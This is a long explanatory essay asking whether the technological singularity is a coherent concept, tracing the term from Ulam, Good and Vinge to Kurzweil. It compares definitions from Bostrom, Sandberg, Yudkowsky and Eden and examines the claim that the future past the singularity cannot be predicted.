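# Is the technological singularity a coherent concept? Unpredictability, incomprehensibility and accelerating change

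## What is the singularity supposed to be?

The technological singularity (or "the Singularity") is a supposed turning point in human history that technology will bring about. Most people who use the term now expect artificial intelligence to cause it. They expect machines to exceed human intelligence and take over invention, after which life will differ from life before as much as human life differs from that of other animals. Other writers use the term for the date past which nobody can forecast, the arrival of minds that people cannot understand, or the steep end of a long acceleration in technology, with or without thinking machines. To judge whether the Singularity is near, or has already started, we first need to know what would count as one.

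### Where the word came from

The idea of a technological singularity is older than the term. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology based on the doubling of coal output. He later extended the law to human thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

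The term comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing and who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. This was a single sentence in a memoir of nearly fifty pages, and because it is a paraphrase, it is unclear which of the two men used the word. It follows a remark by von Neumann that humanity might one day lose interest in science. Ulam wrote a good deal about computers and automata elsewhere in the memoir, but he did not connect them with the singularity.

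In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper that grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, which Stafforini quotes on his website, Good had already used the word "explosion" and left open whether the outcome would be Utopia or extermination.

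Good's argument involves no growth curve or infinite quantity. He raises unpredictability only in an aside, where he says that ultraintelligent machines would design the later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. The *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction includes his recollection that he first said "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and a passage from his January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine. In the column, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly complaining as a novelist that realistic stories set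 more than a century ahead had become impossible to write, unless the author included an intervening nuclear war to keep the world intelligible.

The usual reference is a paper from ten years later, Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). In it, Vinge told a NASA symposium that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He named four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He quoted Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not in the twentieth century, but said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called it a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

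Vinge also described the essence of the singularity in two different ways. In one place he called superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity". Some pages later he said the essence was the "intellectual runaway", in which smarter minds make still smarter minds on a shorter and shorter time scale. A single superhuman machine that never managed to improve on itself would fit the first description but not the second.

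He distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he thought concerned ordinary progress. But he may have read too much into Ulam's sentence. In 2001 he remembered von Neumann as predicting a situation that would be "unknowable". Ulam wrote only that human affairs could not *continue* as before, which is a different claim, because a way of life can end even when people know what will replace it.

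The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the Singularity to a mass readership and returned the emphasis to accelerating technology. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined it as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly transformed. He presented Ulam's sentence as a direct quotation from von Neumann, dropped the words about changes in how people live, and took it to mean that progress is exponential, though Ulam had written only that it accelerates. In Kurzweil's account, people merge with the new intelligence rather than face it from outside. The 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, dates the Singularity to about 2045 and describes people extending their brains with artificial neurons in the cloud. Kurzweil writes that the change is hard to comprehend at the present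 level of intelligence, but that people will improve their minds fast enough to adapt as it happens.

### What a singularity is in mathematics and physics

In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a function has no value, or stops being well behaved in some other way. The function 1/(1 − t) is a simple case. If t stands for time, the value grows as t approaches 1, and near the end each step multiplies it enormously:

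| t | 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | undefined (division by zero) |

Past t = 1 the formula gives finite values again, but at t = 1.1 the value is −10, which is nonsense for a population or an economy. The infinity is a feature of the formula, not of the quantity it describes. Someone who fits this curve to a real quantity should conclude that the curve will stop fitting some time before t = 1, and the formula can't be used to predict what the quantity will do after that.

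Many mathematical singularities involve no infinity. The absolute value of t, which is t without any minus sign, equals zero at t = 0, but its graph has a sharp corner there and no single slope. Vernor Vinge (2005) relied on this wider sense in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, where he explained his choice of word by saying that a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing need become infinite. Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" is a technical term for a point near which a function neither settles towards a value nor grows steadily towards infinity. It is unclear from his sentence whether he meant the technical term or just "fundamental".

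Physicists use the word "singularity" for places where the theory of space and time breaks down. The best known is at the centre of a black hole, where, in the textbook picture given in Lumen Learning's *Black Holes*, matter has infinite density and zero volume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009, last substantially revised in 2025), the leading approach identifies singularities by paths through spacetime that stop after a finite time and cannot be extended, as if a traveller had "run out of world". No strict definition of this kind has satisfied everyone.

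A black hole also has an event horizon, which is easy to confuse with the singularity at its centre. Nothing that crosses this boundary, including light, can get back out, so observers outside can never see what happens inside. Ordinary physics still holds at the horizon, and an astronaut falling into a large enough black hole would cross it without noticing. The known laws fail for everybody at the centre, whereas the horizon only limits what observers outside it can find out.

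The futurist term borrows from both physics and mathematics. Vinge's 1983 image refers to the centre of a black hole, but it is the horizon that blocks the view inside. Kurzweil similarly mixes two ideas in his 2024 book. He describes the physical singularity as the point where the normal laws break down, then says he uses the metaphor because it captures an inability to *comprehend*, which is a fact about the observer. The picture of a curve that shoots upwards comes from mathematics. These ideas do not depend on one another. The function 1/(1 − t) goes to infinity, but its value can be calculated to any number of decimals at every moment before t = 1, and a horizon can hide things without anything near it becoming infinite.

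### Exponential, super-exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time never changes. In everyday speech "exponential" means fast, but a savings account at 2% interest also grows exponentially. Exponential growth is surprising because it becomes visible so late. Kurzweil tells of a lake owner who sees lily pads covering less than 1% of the water and leaves on holiday. The pads keep growing at the same rate, and after seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, they cover the whole lake.

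In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises without limit, so the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential. Kurzweil claims that information technology shows one kind, "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Hyperbolic growth is more extreme. In the example 1/(1 − t), each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date.

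The table compares the three. Each quantity starts at 1 and first doubles after one year. Each entry is the number of years from the start until the quantity reaches a given size.

| Size | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.58 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3.46 | 1.998 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 4.39 | 1.999998 |
| Infinity | never | never | 2 |

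The hyperbolic quantity passes a million about one minute before the end of its second year, and it is the only one of the three with a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil's curves belong in the first two columns, and he accepts that they have no such singularity. He wrote in 2005 that, in mathematical terms, there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", but that the growth would be so steep that people with unimproved brains would experience it as a break. Vinge's 1993 phrase "an exponential runaway" does not describe a mathematical singularity either, if "exponential" is meant strictly.

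### Four ways a concept can fail

Whether the Singularity is a coherent concept is a narrower question than whether it will happen, and a concept can be flawed in more than one way.

A concept can be *ambiguous*, with several meanings under one name. The Singularity has been ambiguous almost from the start, since Ulam's sentence concerns accelerating technology and Vinge's paper concerns superhuman minds. Ambiguity is often harmless. Erik Curiel, in *The Many Definitions of a Black Hole*, finds that physicists in different fields work with conflicting ideas of a black hole, each of which seems sound in its own field. Ambiguity does harm when someone argues for one meaning and draws conclusions about another, for instance by showing that computing gets exponentially cheaper and inferring that the future is unknowable.

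A concept is *inconsistent* if the parts of a single meaning cannot all hold. Vinge's came close to this. He said in a 1995 *Wired* interview (archived by Elon University) that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the Singularity, but two years earlier he had written at some length about what the post-human era might be like, including the jobs that human-level minds might still do in it. By 2005 he was saying that what comes beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which is compatible with his describing it.

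A concept is *vague* if it lacks a test for when it applies. Most useful words are vague at the edges. People can tell night from day, even though nobody can name the second at which dusk becomes night. In 2005 Vinge allowed for a "soft takeoff", a transition lasting years whose exact beginning and end might be debatable. That much vagueness is tolerable. It would be worse if two people could agree on every fact about the world in some year and still have no way to decide whether the Singularity had occurred.

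Last, a concept can be *empty*, meaning that nothing could satisfy it. The phrase "perpetual-motion machine" is clear, but the laws of physics rule out any such machine. A Singularity in which technology literally changed at infinite speed would be empty in the same way, and Kurzweil denies that he means this.

A concept free of all four faults may still describe something that never happens. Napoleon's planned invasion of England never took place, but the idea was coherent. He had an army camped at Boulogne to carry it out, and everyone would have recognised the event. Vinge likewise thought the Singularity was likely but not certain, and he tried to work out what the world would look like without it. In his 1993 scenario, hardware performance levels off in the early 2000s because nobody can automate the design work needed to keep improving it. Machines become very powerful but never wake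 up. By 2005 he had added other symptoms of such a world to watch for, including failures of large software projects and demand for hardware falling behind supply.

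## How many definitions are there, and can they all be true?

Vinge could describe a world without a Singularity because he meant a particular event, the arrival of superhuman minds, but other writers have meant other events. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, collected sixteen statements and left the seventeenth for readers to fill in. Several of the sixteen are not really definitions. The oldest comes from an editor, R. Thornton, who complained in 1847 that mechanical calculators would harm schoolchildren and wondered whether perfected machines might one day find ways to fix their own defects.

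Strictly speaking, a definition is neither true nor false. It specifies what would count as a Singularity. People then make claims about that event, such as that it will come soon or that nobody will understand it, and these claims can contradict each other. Two different definitions don't have to conflict, because they may pick out different events. In writing about the Singularity, definitions and claims are often hard to tell apart because authors build their claims into their definitions.

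### Sorting the definitions

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get people to examine one version of the idea closely. According to Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, and thirteen did. One of them was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that the word covered at least three different things:

- *Verticality*: technological progress becomes so fast at some point that its curve looks almost vertical.
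- *Superintelligence*: somebody creates minds greater than human ones.
- *Unpredictability*: there is a point beyond which people today know very little about the future and have no way of finding out more.

Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three claims but had not made clear whether they all belonged to the definition. He asked what would follow if progress became very fast and superintelligence appeared, but forecasters had described the result quite well. Would there have been no Singularity, or one whose nature Vinge had got wrong? Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one that people should settle to avoid talking past one another. He thought unpredictability should not be part of the definition.

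Vinge's reply largely answered the question. In a passage that Hanson quoted on an email list, Vinge called Verticality "just a plausible side effect of the creation of superintelligence". He argued that natural selection tests changes in the world, while people can test them far more quickly in their heads, so machines that run such simulations faster than brains should bring another leap in speed. During the two-week debate on that list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years or decades of technical progress, and once it exists, it will produce advances that are "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. On this account, the singularity is the creation of superintelligence, fast progress is one of its likely effects, and unpredictability means only that people would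 understand events less well than before.

Hanson was disappointed, writing that Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" and was unwilling to defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. This is a fair complaint about Vinge's forecast but a less fair one about his definition, because a definition should describe the event and leave its date and speed to be argued separately.

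In the 1990s Anders Sandberg, a researcher who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the concept differently, into a *Transcension*, in which people turn into something unknowable, an *Inflexion Point*, at which progress begins to slow down, and a *Prediction Horizon*. He thought Transcension the most dangerous of these ideas because people tend to end discussion by saying that nobody can predict anything about the world after the Singularity, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God.

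Ten years later, Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in use:

| Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology makes it quicker to develop still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
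| Superintelligence | Smarter-than-human minds appear |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict |
| Phase transition | Life or society takes on a new form, for instance when posthumans succeed humans |
| Complexity disaster | Growing complexity brings rising gains but also instability, and ends in a crisis |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down |
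| Infinite progress | Progress in some field reaches infinity at a finite date |

Sandberg wrote that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. He sorted the other definitions into three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. This is close to Bostrom's division, which Sandberg credits.

Even the nine meanings leave open how widely and how quickly a singularity would happen. Sandberg points out that it might be local, if one machine or a small group gets far ahead, or global, if the whole economy changes. It might happen on the timescale of computers or of history. In 2005, Vinge described a "hard takeoff" as one that might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning, and he listed Kurzweil's book as an example of the slower soft takeoff.

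Sandberg also warns that writers conflate things that would probably happen at the same time but need not. Two of the models in his survey show how some of these things could happen without the others.

In the scenario he calls a linear takeover, human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year. Suppose people score 100 on some scale, and machines start at 20 and gain 2 points a year. The machines catch up in year 40 and then become superintelligent, although their progress never speeds up. This may still surprise people, because they notice small differences in ability near their own level but overlook them far below it.

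The other model is the S-shaped, or logistic, curve. It makes the yearly gain in knowledge proportional to X(K − X), where X is the amount people know and K is all that can ever be known. The gain grows at first because each discovery helps to produce more, then shrinks as less remains to be found. It is largest at the inflexion point, where X is half of K. Before then, the curve accelerates if we measure the amount people learn each year, which rises, but not if we measure the percentage growth rate, which falls from the start.

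Some people did use "Singularity" for this halfway point. Krieger, Forste and colleagues wrote *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* for the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists that began in the late 1980s. They argued that technological progress speeds itself up, since farming supports more people and more people have more ideas, but that limits such as the speed of light will eventually slow it down. Progress must therefore be fastest at some moment, and this moment is singular in the sense that it happens only once.

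### Where the strong claims collide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thought the inflexion point was a poor candidate for the Singularity because nothing seems to follow from it. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he asked that an account of the Singularity contain an argument, with premises and a conclusion, and he found three that did. He gave a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" claim for each.

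| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so people can forecast fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Only a mind at least as smart could know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after it appears is absolutely unpredictable |
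| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make minds smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence shoots far past the human level before it meets physical limits |

He observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. The core claims do fit together. If technology speeds up its own progress, it may improve on human intelligence sooner than people expect. Smarter minds would then speed up progress further, and the world would become strange.

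The strong claims of Accelerating Change and Event Horizon conflict over what happens after superhuman minds appear. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's Law, the long-running trend of chips holding more and more components, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the future is absolutely unpredictable from that arrival onwards, those predictions are worthless. The claims don't conflict about the time before the arrival. Vinge used trends in computer hardware to argue that superhuman intelligence was near, and someone can consistently trust a curve up to a certain date and distrust it after that.

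Accelerating Change also conflicts with the Intelligence Explosion, but over speed. Suppose computing power doubles every two years. Someone who extends the curve will expect ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, to take twenty years. If machines take over the research and cut the doubling time to a month, the same increase takes ten months. A forecast based on the old exponential would then give the wrong dates, even if growth still followed a smooth curve of some other shape.

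The conflict between Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion is easier to miss, because Vinge accepted parts of both. Anyone who expects an explosion is predicting that superhuman minds will try to design still smarter minds and succeed. If those minds were absolutely unpredictable, we could not foresee whether they would do that or lose interest in the project. If superhuman minds appear, at most one of the three strong claims can be true as stated.

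Kurzweil had to choose between these definitions in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), an exchange with the philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement. They discuss the Singularity as a "wall", beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future, and as a "surge", a historically brief but continuous passage from human to posthuman life. More also described a version, which he associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which AI leaves people behind. More expected a surge, and Kurzweil agreed that his own trends implied at least a surge. Kurzweil argued that a wall would require change to become infinite, whereas a surge fits exponential growth.

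The claim about walls is mistaken, because a horizon can hide what lies beyond it without anything becoming infinite. But Kurzweil's choice of the surge fits the rest of his view. He wants to keep his dated forecasts, so he gives up the claim that the future is incomprehensible to everyone. He said in the exchange that changes will always be comprehensible to *someone*, who may be a superintelligence.

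### Four possible futures

Contradictory claims do not show that the definitions exclude one another. We can see how the definitions are related by applying each of them to the four imaginary futures below.

*Steady growth.* Computing, medicine and materials improve at the constant percentage rates that forecasters expected. After some decades people live far longer and their lives look nothing like those of their grandparents, but no machine ever surpasses the best human minds across most fields.

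*Slow superintelligence.* Machines gain about the same amount of ability every year. They overtake the best human minds close to the date forecasters gave, and the following decades also go roughly as expected. The pace of change stays about the same.

In the *burst and plateau* scenario, machines begin to design their successors and within two years are far more capable than any human. During that time, nobody can predict what will happen even a month ahead. Then the machines run into physical limits, their ability levels off, and forecasting becomes possible again.

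*Collapse.* A fault spreads through tightly connected power, payment and food systems. Most people die, technology falls back two centuries, and no forecaster had considered anything like it.

| Definition of the Singularity | Steady growth | Slow superintelligence | Burst and plateau | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating technology transforms human life for good | Yes | No | Yes | No |
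| Superintelligence appears | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The future becomes impossible to predict | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Machine intelligence explodes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Technological progress is at its fastest | No | No | Yes | Yes, just before the collapse |
| Progress becomes infinite | No | No | No | No |

Acceleration, superintelligence and unpredictability each have a different pattern of answers, so no two of these definitions are equivalent. Each is also the only definition that some case meets. For example, steady growth meets only the acceleration definition, and slow superintelligence meets only the superintelligence definition. All the definitions except infinite progress agree about the burst and plateau, which probably explains why the ambiguity lasted so long. People who assume the future will look something like the burst have little reason to ask which of its features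 makes it a Singularity.

The burst and plateau also shows that one future can satisfy several definitions at once, even when the strong claims conflict. The intelligence explosion happens much as Yudkowsky's strong claim describes, but forecasts based on the old exponential curve fail, and the future is unpredictable only until the plateau, when forecasting resumes.

Few people would call the collapse a Singularity, although Sandberg's list could include it as a complexity disaster. In his 2005 talk, Vinge listed catastrophe among the reasons the Singularity might not happen, but added that the Singularity could itself be catastrophic. He can say both because he does not define it by unpredictability alone. Someone who does must either accept the collapse as a Singularity or add a condition to exclude it. The obvious condition is that superhuman minds must cause the unpredictability, and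 the definition then depends largely on superintelligence.

Infinite progress fails in every column because no real machine or economy can become infinite. The economist Kendiukhov (2020) still argues for building a definition on it in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*. He calls a singularity "weak" when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and "strong" when machine intelligence approaches infinity at a finite date. He points out that growth before a weak singularity may be linear or slower. He prefers the strong version for his model because people disagree about how to compare machines with humans and so can dispute any particular threshold, whereas a quantity that goes to infinity passes all of them.

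This makes the definition precise, but it is still empty if taken literally, as Kendiukhov accepts. He treats the infinity as a sign that the system must change its behaviour around that date. If so, the change is the event that matters in the real world, and the model gives an approximate time for it but very little information about what it would be like.

### The case for a single meaning

The computer scientist Amnon Eden has made the best-known attempt to show that the main accounts of the Singularity agree. He and his colleagues organised conference sessions on the subject in 2009 and 2010, then invited experts with opposing views to contribute to a book, in which a short rebuttal followed each essay. In their introduction, *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) described the Singularity broadly as "an event or phase" that will radically change human civilisation.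 In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) recalls that the group had struggled to assess the criticisms because it was unclear what the critics were attacking. Accounts of the Singularity disagreed about its causes, its timescale, and whether it would involve machines or enhanced people.

Eden concluded that, despite these differences, all careful accounts of a Singularity by the middle of this century share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. The 2012 definition left out superintelligence only because its authors thought it was implied.

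The proposal is attractive because it fits the burst and plateau, which nearly everyone would call a Singularity, and excludes the collapse and steady growth, which have no superintelligence. It also makes it easier to see what some disputes are about. Eden, for example, reads the physicist Eric Chaisson as accepting acceleration and superintelligence but rejecting discontinuity. Chaisson measures the evolution of stars, living things and machines by the energy that flows through each gram, and he sees no reason to think that superintelligence would be a more important step than earlier ones.

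But von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reported it, does not fit, because it has acceleration and a turning point but no superhuman minds. Max More noted this in 2002. Eden could reply that he was describing only accounts that place the event in the first half of this century, and Ulam gave no date. But Eden also traces the modern term to this sentence and calls it the canonical definition when he explains discontinuity, so it should have the common features.

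Kurzweil's smooth curves are a harder test. They contain acceleration and lead to superintelligence, but they have no jump in level or growth rate. The only candidate for a discontinuity is a change in kind, from biological human life to something else. Eden's wording allows for this, since he says that the turning point may last a few hours or be spread over decades. He also uses "discontinuity" for the failure of a measure, as when IQ scores cease to mean anything for minds far above the human range, and for an event horizon that hides the future. These are different things, because a smooth curve can pass through a turning point in history, and an IQ test can become useless without making the future any harder to foresee.

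So the ambiguity has moved from the word "singularity" to the word "discontinuity". On Eden's account, Chaisson and Kurzweil both expect a long acceleration that leads to superhuman minds, and neither needs a break in the curve. Yet Kurzweil counts as a believer in the Singularity and Chaisson as an opponent, and the main difference seems to be how important each thinks the step is. Two people could agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about whether it includes a discontinuity in this sense.

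"Acceleration" has a similar problem. Eden applies it to growth in intelligence, computation per dollar, economic output and energy flow, and to the shrinking gaps between milestones in evolution. One of these can accelerate without the others. Computing has become vastly cheaper over decades when rich countries' economies grew at fairly steady rates.

Eden also considers the term ambiguous because journalists confuse two kinds of account. Most accounts of superintelligent machines treat them as a great danger, while most accounts of enhanced people describe an escape from disease and ageing. This seems a lesser fault than he suggests, because the word "election" covers both victories and defeats and nobody thinks it ambiguous for that reason. The confusion does harm when a critic refutes a forecast about enhanced people and thinks the same argument refutes forecasts about dangerous machines.

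### A family of ideas

If no set of features is common to every account, "Singularity" may work the way the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought "game" does. Chess, football and patience have no single feature that makes them all games, but they resemble one another in various ways, as members of a family do. Von Neumann's remark shares acceleration with Kurzweil's account, which shares superintelligence with the linear takeover. The linear takeover and von Neumann's remark have almost nothing in common except the idea that life afterwards would be very different.

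A loose family can still be useful if its features usually occur together. John Smart, a futurist whom Danaylov quotes, builds this assumption into his definition. He expects technology to become fully autonomous in its own development, or to surpass human minds in complexity, or to improve itself almost instantly from a human point of view. If only one of these happens at first, he expects the others to follow soon. If they do, it will matter little which feature people chose as the definition, because their disagreement will be brief. In a slow superintelligence scenario, the others don't follow soon, and people could argue for decades about whether the Singularity had taken place.

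Defenders of the word can fairly point out that many scientific terms start out this way. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced "gene" in 1909, when nobody knew what a gene was made of, and biologists have revised its meaning several times since. But biologists could experiment on organisms, and they had to change their definitions to fit the results. Nobody has a Singularity to examine, so writers can keep incompatible definitions for as long as they like. There has been some progress in the more than forty years since Vinge tied the word to machine intelligence. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Sandberg arrived at much the same three groups, though Sandberg knew the work of the other two.

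The philosopher David Chalmers dealt with the many definitions by keeping the word "singularity" and fixing its core meaning as an intelligence explosion. Nick Bostrom largely gave the word up. He says at the start of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that it is not about the "miscellaneous notions" sometimes grouped under the heading of the singularity.

The problem with a loose definition is clearest when somebody announces that the Singularity has already happened, as several people did in 2026. Damien Sullivan had made a similar claim in the 1998 debate among Finney and colleagues. He argued that companies and markets already make things that no single mind could fully understand, such as a Boeing 747, and that superhuman achievement had therefore arrived long ago. Whether he was right depends on whether a company counts as a superhuman mind or only as many human minds working together.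 Vinge included a gradual version of this idea among his scenarios, and recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had said this version of the Singularity took place centuries ago.

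## Can the singularity be defined as the point where prediction fails?

If the Singularity means only that people can no longer foresee the future, one could easily say it has already happened, because people have often felt that way. The best-known image for this meaning comes from a 1993 paper by Vinge, who wrote that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their stories about godlike technology millions of years ahead, but by then even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to an age after humans.

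Vinge recalls submitting a story early in his career that resembled one about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online encyclopaedia that Yudkowsky helped to found, quotes his account, in which the editor John Campbell replied that Vinge could not write this story and neither could anyone else. But a novelist has to know much more about a character than a forecaster does, including how it talks and what it wants, so somebody may be able to predict how such a story ends even if nobody can write it.

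The wall could stand for any of three claims:

- *Strong*: nobody can know anything about the world after a certain date.
- *Weak*: people can know less about the world after that date than earlier generations could know about their own futures.
- *Relative*: a particular observer cannot usefully forecast a particular matter beyond a certain date, which is that observer's prediction horizon.

### If nobody can know anything

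In his comment for Hanson's 1998 symposium, Bostrom noted that the strong claim would make caution pointless. If nobody can foresee how present actions will affect the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to bring it about in one way rather than another. This suggests that few people believe the claim, though it doesn't refute it, since a true claim can have unwelcome consequences. Vinge also wrote in his 1993 paper that we are free to set the initial conditions and can make things happen in "less inimical" ways. He compared this to starting an avalanche and admitted that the right nudge might not be clear, but his advice makes sense only if some nudges are more likely than others to end well.

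Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, objected that prediction does not require certainty. A forecaster only has to give different futures different probabilities. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who followed the campaign could see that he very probably would. On this account, the strong claim is true only if people have no reason to think any future after the Singularity is more likely than any other.

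Nielsen thought that people already had such grounds, because they can rule out some futures. Relativity makes it very unlikely that any machine, however clever, will send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics that had been available since the 1920s. People can therefore discover new limits on future technology without discovering new physics. Computer science supplies limits too. One of Nielsen's examples was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of using a short description of an enormous logic circuit to work out what the circuit will output. Mathematicians have proved that no conventional computer can solve every case efficiently.

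In his replies to the commentators, Vinge recalled that he or one of his characters had once suggested that a post-Singularity world could attain any goal that humans can state and objectively measure. He accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that such a world could not attain.

Physical limits like these tell us little about what will happen. Someone in 1900 who knew that perpetual-motion machines are impossible knew something true about the year 2000, but hardly anything about what life would be like then. Nielsen himself was unsure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions. Still, a few facts about physics refute the claim that nobody can know anything about the future.

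A defender might weaken the claim slightly and say that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity except what the laws of nature forbid. A critic may object that this contradicts itself, because "nobody can know what the world will be like after 2045" is already a claim about the world after 2045. The defender can reasonably answer that people can know where their knowledge stops without knowing what lies beyond. For example, an astronomer can calculate the size of a black hole's event horizon from its mass without learning anything about the inside.

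But the sailor can see the edge of the paper, and the astronomer has a theory of gravity. A futurist also needs a reason to put the limit of prediction at one date rather than another. Vinge's reason is that superhuman minds will by then be directing progress and will invent things people would never have thought of. That is already a fairly detailed description of what lies beyond the limit, since it includes minds, their aims, and their success in pursuing them.

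### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky uses chess to show how someone can know a good deal about a superior mind without being able to predict what it will do next. The example in Arbital is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers were weaker players, so they could not have predicted all its moves, but they knew it would try to win and would beat nearly any opponent. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as people become more confident in a chess program's strength, they become surer of the result but less sure of the next move.

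Being uncertain about an opponent's moves doesn't make you equally uncertain about the result. Imagine a second opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of its turns, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue would be to make each legal move. You might give 40% to a knight move, 25% to a pawn move and 2% to giving up the queen, for example. RandomBlue then picks its move at random with those probabilities. You are exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as you are about Deep Blue's, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue.

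A surprising move also means opposite things in the two games. If Deep Blue gives up its queen, it has probably found something you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner than you thought. If RandomBlue gives up its queen, its random choice was probably a bad move, and your chances have improved.

Defining the singularity as the point where prediction fails is incomplete unless the definition specifies which prediction fails. Someone forecasting a game between Deep Blue and an amateur would fail to predict the moves but would correctly predict the result.

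In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) turned the claim about moves into a short proof. If a person could always predict exactly what a superintelligence would decide, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could always predict its decisions exactly.

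The proof covers only predictions that are both exact and reliable, and Yampolskiy grants that people might do better than chance. For the proof to hold, the task must also be complex enough for superior intelligence to matter, since a careful child can play noughts and crosses as well as any machine. The predictor must also work without equipment, because somebody with a second copy of a chess program could usually predict its moves without being good at chess.

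The comparison with chess also works less well outside games. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal, and the rules limited it to legal chess moves. Yampolskiy stresses that there are countless ways to reach any goal, most of them with side effects that people would hate. Even if we know that a machine will achieve its goal, we still do not know what else it will affect in the process.

We can still predict something without knowing the goal, though less than if we knew it. Arbital imagines people finding a giant alien machine they cannot explain. They could guess that its metal pipes are hard so that they keep their shape, and that its superconducting cables carry power efficiently, without knowing what the power is for. Bostrom made bolder predictions in 1998, some of which Yampolskiy quotes. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of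 light, and rival agents to behave roughly as economists would predict. He also thought that a superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it. If so, forecasters could reduce the future to a fairly small number of "tracks", each leading to whatever state of the world best served one set of values.

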